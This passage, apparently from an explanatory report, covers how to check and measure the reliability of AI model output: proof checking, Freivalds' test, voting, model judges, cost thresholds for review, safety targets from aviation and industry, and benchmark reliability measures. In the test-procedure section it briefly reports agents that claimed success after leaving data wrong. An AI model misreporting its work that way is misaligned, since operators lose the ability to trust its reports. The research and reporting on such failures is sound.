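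Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the October results matched the original problems. Confirming this is a much smaller job than checking the proofs. One 199-page paper proves a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who has read those nine lines can rely on the kernel to check the proof.

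A Lean proof need not follow the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two proofs differ in the case of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. If the formal statement matches the written theorem, the theorem is proved either way, but Lean's check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The paper also shows that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That is a worst-case result, and a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version.

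Counting successful checks can be misleading too. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a shared proof project that received a contribution containing 21 kernel-checked theorems. None was a step toward the theorem the project needed, which remained unproved. Similarly, a program that has to issue refunds can pass 200 tests without any of them covering refunds.

Even when a proof is correct and proves the right statement, only people can judge whether the paper is clear and what the result is good for. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied another release on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

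### How a check can be easier than the task

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of program checking in 1989. Proving that a program is right on every input is hard, so they proposed checking each answer as it comes. Their checker may call the program again on related inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on all inputs, and reject with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong, whatever caused the error. They also wanted the checker to be faster than the program, not counting those calls, so that it could not repeat the computation along with its bugs. The guarantee against wrong answers does not depend on how the program works, so it extends to answers from a language model.

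A certifying algorithm makes the check easier by returning evidence with each answer. Suppose an organiser wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the algorithm returns a seating plan. If it is impossible, the algorithm can always return a ring of an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next, such as three people who have all quarrelled with one another. A few lines of code can check either result.

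Developers can ask a model for evidence in the same way. A model answering a question about a contract can quote the exact words it relied on, and a program can confirm that they appear in the contract. This is only a partial check, because a genuine quotation may not support the answer. Some claims, such as that a large program contains no security flaw, have no short evidence.

Freivalds' test, from the 1970s, shows how much work a good check can save. Suppose someone offers $C$ as the product of two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$. Multiplying them again by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. The test instead draws a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about $3n^2$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Here is a small case with one wrong entry:

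$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1,1)$, $A(Br)$ is $(41, 93)$ and $Cr$ is $(41, 94)$, so the test rejects $C$. With $r = (1,0)$, both products are $(19, 43)$, so the test accepts $C$ despite the error. Of the four possible vectors, only $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ reveal the error.

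Any wrong matrix $C$ passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is wrong, and every entry of $r$ except $r_j$ is fixed, then changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row $i$. The two sides can therefore agree in that row for at most one of the two values. A wrong product passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds, while a correct product always passes. These bounds hold even if someone chose $C$ to cheat the check, provided that the program draws $r$ after it receives $C$.

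### The error left after a partial check

Most office checks have no such guarantee, so their value depends on the false acceptance rate, $f$, the share of wrong outputs that a checker lets through. For instance, international bank account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits, and a random wrong number passes about one time in 97, so $f$ is about 1%.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 account numbers and gets 900 right. The checker accepts all 900, along with about one of the 100 wrong ones. One of the 901 accepted numbers is therefore wrong, or about 0.11%. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$ and the checker accepts every correct output, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

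$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, about 1% of the outputs the same checker accepts are wrong, and at $p = 0.1$, about 8% are. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds of a wrong output are $(1-p)/p$, and the check multiplies them by $f$. A second check multiplies them by its own rate only if the two checks miss different errors.

The value of $f$ also depends on which mistakes the model makes. The IBAN test catches every misread single digit, so $f$ is zero for those errors. If the model enters the wrong supplier's valid IBAN, it always passes, so $f$ is 1. An estimate of $f$ based on random errors can therefore be far too low for the errors a model actually makes.

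Retrying a task until its output passes can be dangerous when the check is partial, though it is safe when the check is complete. Suppose a model always succeeds on half its tasks and never succeeds on the rest, and each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing. With one attempt per task, about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. With up to 20 attempts, 18% of the impossible tasks produce an output that passes, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises to about 15%. With no limit on attempts, that share reaches 50%. A developer who allows retries should keep the limit low and send tasks that still fail to a person.

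### Voting among repeated runs

Where no checker exists, a developer can run the model several times and take the most common answer. If three runs are each right with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

Voting over five runs gives a success rate of 0.991. Voting lowers the success rate when $p$ is below one half and the wrong runs agree. At $p = 0.4$, three votes lower it to 0.352.

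This calculation doesn't hold when errors recur on every run. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time overall, but on 8% of tasks it always gives the same wrong answer. On the remaining 92%, it is right about 97.8% of the time. A vote of three then succeeds on 91.9% of tasks instead of 97.2%, and extra runs can't raise that above 92%.

Using different models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

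*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well voting can work when errors are nearly independent. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

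Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers for each move until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree, the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes with probability

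$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single run would average about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. Requiring a lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. MAKER finished with no errors, using at least three calls per move.

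The steps suited voting unusually well. Each had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by exact match. The model had all the information it needed, including the strategy, so the right answer was much more likely than any wrong one. Errors also varied between runs. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times.

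A few steps were still much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Accepting long replies and repairing badly formatted ones led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong, so MAKER discarded both kinds of reply and sampled again.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without a model. They chose it to test long chains of steps, so the result is evidence for voting but doesn't justify replacing the program with a model. Reading the amount on each of a thousand receipts resembles MAKER's steps more than writing a thousand summaries does, because two good summaries rarely match word for word, and a person or another model has to check whether they mean the same thing.

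### Using a second model as a judge

A second model can read the first model's output and approve or reject it. It is not a checker in the strict sense, because its verdict is also a model's output, but the formula for the remaining error still applies. The difficulty is finding $f$, the share of wrong answers that the second model approves. Suppose it approves 10% of wrong answers in general but 60% of the first model's wrong answers, because both models make the same mistakes. At $p = 0.9$, the remaining error is 6.25%, not the 1.1% calculated from the general rate.

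Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match those of the model it is judging.

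Adding judges has diminishing returns for the same reason. Among the works cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) is a study of judging panels titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula for equally correlated votes gives a sense of how this can happen. If the correlation between any two of $n$ judges is $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

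independent votes. A correlation of 0.44 reduces nine judges to two, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.3.

A model judge is most useful when its task is easier than the original one. The task may be easier because the judge has evidence the first model lacked, or because it only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a reply to a customer states the refund deadline given in the policy. Before relying on the judge's approval, a developer should test it on real mistakes made by the model it will judge, with people deciding which outputs are wrong. A judge that hasn't passed such a test can still help by choosing which outputs a person reads first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar division of labour useful in their audit. Ordinary programs caught mechanical faults with little effort, and language models could look for mismatches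 of meaning, but people had to verify what the models found.

Open-ended work is harder for models both to judge and to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, links the contrast with coding and mathematics to training, where developers can automatically reward a right answer only if a program can recognise it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. When they first tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

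Weak checks and low success rates therefore often occur together, and their effects multiply. If a model is right 95% of the time and its checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong outputs, about one in 19,000 accepted outputs is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time and a judge approves 30% of its mistakes, one in six accepted outputs is wrong.

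## Setting the error rate a task can bear

Whether one wrong output in six is too many depends on what a wrong output costs. Nobody minds if the outputs are suggested names for a folder, but for bank transfers one in a thousand may be too many. Five quantities turn the cost of an error into a tolerable rate:

- $q$, the error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check.
- $L$ is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
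- $d$ is the share of errors that a check catches, or one minus the false acceptance rate $f$.
- $r$ is the cost of repairing an error that the check has caught.
- $c$ is the cost of checking one output.

Without a check, errors cost $qL$ per output on average. With one, the operator pays $c$ every time, $r$ for each caught error and $L$ for each missed one, which averages $c + qdr + q(1-d)L$. The check pays when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to

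$$q\,d\,(L-r) > c.$$

In an illustrative case, a model fills in invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, a check catches 90% of the errors, and each repair costs 2 dollars. If an uncaught error costs 50 dollars, catching it saves 48, so the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 48, or about 0.86 dollars per invoice. A program that compares totals costs far less and is worth running, but a human review costing 1.50 dollars is not. If an uncaught error costs 5,000 dollars, the check is worth about 90 dollars per invoice, which justifies both. An undo lowers $L$ if someone uses it in time, which makes checking beforehand less valuable.

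Dividing both sides by $d(L-r)$ gives the highest error rate at which skipping the check makes sense. For the 1.50-dollar review, that is about 3.5% when an error costs 50 dollars and one in 3,000 when it costs 5,000. Checks run as code cost so little that they are almost always worth running. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that such a check takes microseconds, while a model acting as judge takes seconds and uses tokens. At a hundredth of a cent per check, skipping it makes sense only below about two errors in a million, even when an error costs just 50 dollars.

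A check can save more than it costs while the operation still loses money. In the 5,000-dollar case, the errors that the check misses cost 10 dollars per invoice. If the model saves only 4 dollars of a clerk's time per invoice, the firm needs a second check or should keep the clerk. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check stops 5% of correct invoices and reviewing each one costs 2 dollars of someone's time, that adds about 10 cents per invoice.

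The work of checking output varies more between tasks than people tend to expect. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can be worth using even when people review every output, if checking is much quicker than producing, as in copying fields out of forms. It is not worth using where checking takes nearly as long as deciding. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the US food-benefit programme. Where both methods reached the target error rate, reviewing by risk alone typically cost 8.0 times as much as a method that also used AI flags, if a person could check a flag in two and a half minutes. At ten minutes per flag, the ratio fell to 4.2.

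### How long to keep checking

The longer a person checks, the more errors they are likely to catch. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which a reader has a constant chance per minute of finding an error that is there. If finding one takes five minutes on average, a one-minute check catches roughly a fifth of the errors. If a missed error loses ten hours and a caught one takes ten minutes to repair, the formula (now in minutes) becomes $q \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 590 > 1$, so the check saves time on average when the error rate $q$ is above about 0.85%.

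When the model's error rate is above that threshold, a worker who knows the rate keeps checking until about 0.85% of drafts are sent with errors, however many were wrong at the start. A better model therefore saves checking time, but it reduces the errors that reach customers only once its error rate falls below the threshold. This result depends on the assumed search curve and holds only roughly for other curves.

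A wrong estimate of $q$ can lose more time than it saves. In this model, a worker who believes the drafts are ten times more accurate than they are can save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested the same mistake on an AI reviewer checking figures from company filings, where 30% of the drafts contained an error. When he told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. When he gave it the true rate, no drafts went out with a wrong figure.

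### Where an average loss misleads

The formula uses an average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes this pattern as common for agents, with most failures harmless and some catastrophic. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost 10 dollars each and the other costs a million. The average loss is about 1,010 dollars, but someone who looks at 100 past errors has a 90% chance of seeing only 10-dollar errors, and would then set $L$ at 10.

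The value of $d$ can mislead in the same way. A format check that catches 90% of the cheap errors and none of the expensive ones prevents less than 1% of the loss. It is safer to apply the formula to each kind of error separately and add the results. If a million-dollar loss would bankrupt a firm, it should set a separate limit on errors that could cause one, because it could not stay in business long enough to offset the loss with later savings.

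Errors also take more work to fix the later someone finds them. In 50 working spreadsheets, one mistake affected about ten cells on average, according to figures that *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) takes from an earlier study. A wrong supplier address is easy to fix on the day, but a month later it may also be in the payment system, the tax records and a dozen letters. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, similarly says that the probability of a hidden dangerous fault in protective equipment keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the fault.

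The loss from an error has to include other people's losses. The sub-postmasters had to pay for false shortfalls that Horizon reported, so a calculation from the Post Office's accounts alone would have greatly underestimated the cost of an error. In the invoice example, an error that costs the firm 50 dollars might cost its customer another 200. Counting both raises the value of the check from 0.86 dollars to about 4.46, which makes the human review worth its cost.

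A rare error becomes routine when a task runs often enough. An error that occurs once in a million payments would occur about once in 137 years at an office that makes 20 payments a day, but twice a day at a bank that makes two million. The same applies to records with many fields. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that 2.12% of the fields at one research site were wrong before correction. Each person's record had about 690 fields, and 44% of these records had at least one error.

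### Errors over a chain of steps

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, all of which must be right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a task succeed 37% of the time, and the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, all 100 steps succeed 90% of the time. To succeed on 95% of 100-step tasks, an agent can get only about one step in 1,950 wrong.

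Real errors are seldom independent. At the West African site, more than half the records had no errors, and the rest had about 33 each. If the errors had been independent, practically every record would have contained one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports a similar split: runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. It treats independence as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed.

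In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of subtasks attempted separately. If subtasks failed independently, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which checked earlier steps only when later ones depended on them.

The formula $p^n$ underestimates the chance of success when an agent, or something monitoring it, corrects errors during the task. If nine in ten errors are corrected before they do harm, an agent that succeeds on 99% of its steps does as well as one that succeeds on 99.9% and corrects nothing. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often failed to recover after making one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that finding and correcting the first error matters more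 than making errors rarer, and that a signal from outside the agent can supply the correction.

When a complete check exists and the steps are reversible, frequent checking can save a great deal of work. Consider a task of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success and independent errors. An operator who checks only at the end and restarts after a failure needs about 273 steps on average. Checking after every ten steps and repeating only the failed block reduces that to about 111.

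### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have long set error rates by the harm that a failure can do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator on aircraft systems, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
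| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

These are rates per hour, so an operation that runs 1,000 times an hour would need a failure rate per run 1,000 times lower. No test could directly demonstrate the lowest rate, one in a billion, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. The FAA therefore treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it also accepts evidence from a disciplined development process.

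The FAA also requires that no single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It counts several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. By that standard, two runs of the same model that approve the same action count as one safeguard. For hidden failures that could contribute to a serious accident, one accepted method limits the failure rate multiplied by the time a fault can go unnoticed to one in 1,000. A part that fails once in 10,000 hours would need a check at least every ten hours.

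Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective systems such as automatic shut-off valves. *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance*, a 2014 standard from the Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), lets a SIL 1 system fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range for SIL 4 as one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. These limits cover the whole system, so LANL adds up the failure probabilities of the sensor, the control logic and the valve. A model that was wrong 2% of the time could not be a necessary part of a SIL 2 system, because the whole system may fail at most 1% of the times it is needed.

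People do not meet the stricter levels either. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to act correctly one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best. Those figures are for responding to alarms, but they are a reason to be cautious about any design whose only safeguard is a person clicking "approve".

### The person or program doing the work now

For most office work, the relevant standard is the error rate of the person or system that does the job now. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averaged results from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets.

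| Work | Average error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typing data in once | 0.29% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Two people typing the same data, with differences resolved | 0.14% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Extracting data from medical records | 6.57% of fields | Garza and colleagues |
| Building a spreadsheet | 3.9% of cells | Panko |

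A model that gets 2% of fields wrong would thus make about seven times as many errors as a typist and a third as many as the average person extracting data from medical records. But error rates vary widely around these averages. At the West African project's best site, only 0.015% of fields were wrong before correction, less than a hundredth of the rate at its worst site. The method of counting errors can also change the rate by a factor of two or more, so a firm should measure its own staff and the model the same way.

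Many firms will be surprised by their own error rate. At 3.9% per cell, a chain of 25 calculations would contain at least one error 63% of the time if errors were independent. Detailed inspections found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. Panko also reports that people who build spreadsheets are usually far too confident in them, because they remember the errors they fixed and never learn about the ones they missed.

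People are even worse at finding existing errors. In nine experiments, spreadsheet inspectors found 60% of them on average. If $d$ is 60% instead of 90%, the review in the 50-dollar example is worth 0.58 dollars per invoice instead of 0.86.

If an ordinary program can do the job, the model should be measured against that program. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compares a program with manual double entry on 100 lung-function reports in a fixed layout. The program's results were fully reproducible, while the manual entry contained six errors in 1,100 values. For those reports, a model that was only as accurate as manual entry would be a worse choice than the program.

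When a model is faster than a person but makes more errors, Lijo divides the time it saves per task by the extra errors it makes per task. The model saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less time than the result. If it saves 18 minutes per task and makes three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using as long as an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, a much older model, on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had it and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, which is little more than the time the task took without it.

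## Measuring how often a model errs on the task

These calculations all need the model's error rate on the task itself, and its score on other tasks is a poor substitute. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs for an online shop but only 8% for a car insurer. A firm that wants to know how often a model misreads its invoices has to test it on those invoices.

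### A test procedure

Most of the steps below come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

1. Collect cases from real work and write down what counts as a correct result for each. If the task changes stored data, compare the final data with what it should be. An agent's own report is weak evidence. On average, a tenth of the failures in Li and colleagues' tests were changes that went through but left the data wrong, and the agent sometimes reported success.
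2. Fix the pass marks before the first run, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. If a threshold needs tuning, tune it on one set of cases and test it on another.
3. Run each case several times, and restore the data between runs so that one run's booking doesn't affect the next.
4. Reword each request without changing its meaning, and run it again.
5. Make some tool calls time out or return errors, and change details such as date formats and field names.
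6. After each run, ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and compare its answers with the results.
7. Count broken rules by severity, even in runs that succeeded. An agent that pays the right refund without checking the customer's identity has still broken a rule.

Each run's log should include the versions of the model, prompt and tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that the cost per success should include failed attempts and the time people spend on review.

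### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time. If a case succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

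Suppose a case succeeds in four of five runs. Any two of the five runs include at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Averaging either measure over all the cases gives the score for the whole test.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when a complete check can identify a successful run and failed runs do no harm, whereas pass^k is relevant when the model's output takes effect directly.

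Comparing pass@5 with pass^5 also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular cases. Two agents could each succeed in half their runs. If the first always succeeds on half the cases and always fails on the rest, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. If the second has an even chance on every case, its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. The first agent is much easier to use, because a firm can learn which cases not to give it.

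Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times (its pass^20). If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved only about one task in 3,500 all 20 times, so most of its failures came from a limited set of tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

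### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. From GAIA they used the 165 validation questions, which require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. From τ-bench they used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, though this setting does not remove all variation. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users.

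Their measure of outcome consistency shows whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If a task succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/4. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the task's score:

$$1-4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2.$$

Five successes in five runs give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score has to be read with the success rate. Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2. A score for several tasks combined can hide lower consistency on one of them. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), consistency was 0.86 overall across four tasks but 0.73 on one.

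Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

When requests were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where reading a request slightly differently can lead a model to run a different web search. Tool faults reduced accuracy much less, although the test was mild. The test program injected a fault into 20% of calls, but its published pseudocode then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. At those rates, only about 2% of calls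 would return an error to the agent.

The models' stated confidence became better calibrated, or closer to their actual success rate, with Claude models doing best. Users can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check, because a model that succeeds 70% of the time can be well calibrated by reporting 70% confidence in every answer. Models generally got better at giving correct answers higher confidence on τ-bench, but this ability stalled or declined on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, so an operator should test a model's confidence before using it to choose cases for human review.

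Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If four runs in 100 break a rule, three with low severity and one with high, the score is still about 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. A firm should likewise report the number of severe violations separately.

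Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and that other measures would also be reasonable. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, can make mistakes. Running the agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy.

### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

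Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy until models are perfectly accurate, which they are far from being on realistic tasks. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. For example, one may fail on a known set of cases while the other fails unpredictably.

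The consistency formula implies that an average success rate of $a$ guarantees a consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This lower bound is 0 at a 50% success rate, 0.74 at 93% and 0.96 at 99%, so a model that usually succeeds must be nearly perfect to guarantee high consistency.

Later results partly support the objection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on 39 tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. The models succeeded in 93% of runs, and the most accurate model was also the most consistent. But high accuracy didn't make their failures easier to predict. Their stated confidence averaged only 32% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, even Claude Opus 5 isn't accurate enough for its accuracy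 to guarantee much consistency.

### Repeatability in financial tasks

Financial firms care particularly about repeatability because an auditor may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and writing database queries, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B matched in only 12.5% of runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 81–100% for the small models and 3.5–36% for the large one.

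Khatchadourian and Franco's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that inconsistency comes with size and that regulated work should use small models. The Thinking Machines team got 1,000 identical replies from a much larger model by changing the server's arithmetic, so size alone does not prevent repeatability. Khatchadourian and Franco also measured only whether the text matched, and they note that this doesn't show whether the text was right. Consistency also depended on the kind of task. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries every time, but none gave identical answers every time to questions about filings.

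An agent can reach the same decision on repeated runs in different ways, which an auditor who saw only the decisions would miss. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases in July 2026. On average, 94–95% of a case's runs reached the most common decision, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls with the same inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 passed the problem to a person on all three runs. Two of the runs had found a record of 50 similar cases, while the third had searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing.

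The log can also contain the same error in every run. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs, and the records still matched perfectly. A second log, kept by the program that executes the calls, revealed every deletion.

The number of repeats affects these figures as well. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The probability that all $k$ runs agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Two models can be compared on this measure only if both were run the same number of times.

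Average scores can make a model look steadier than it is. In *QuantEval* (2026), average scores on finance questions varied by less than half a percentage point across three runs. But *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 benchmark tasks and found that between 18% and 46% of them got a different score, depending on the model. The averages barely moved because the rises and falls cancelled out, but a bank's customers would notice the individual changes.

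### What a clean test can prove

A test without failures does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence, which is approximately

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The error rate could still be almost 1% after 300 runs without an error, and 26% after ten. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the 26% figure as a reason not to let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals.

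In the invoice example, skipping the 1.50-dollar review made sense below an error rate of about 3.5% if an error cost 50 dollars, and below one in 3,000 if it cost 5,000 dollars. It would take about 85 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 3.5%, and about 9,000 to show that it is below one in 3,000. To show that the rate is below 1%, a firm needs 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the required number of runs for any number of failures, and *READY or Not* (2026) uses it to qualify agents for business use.

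The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of the same case usually aren't. Suppose a firm runs a model on 30 invoices, ten times each, without an error. If the model always gets a given invoice right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add nothing, and the test shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but estimating the error rate on future work requires many different cases.

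### Testing again after an update

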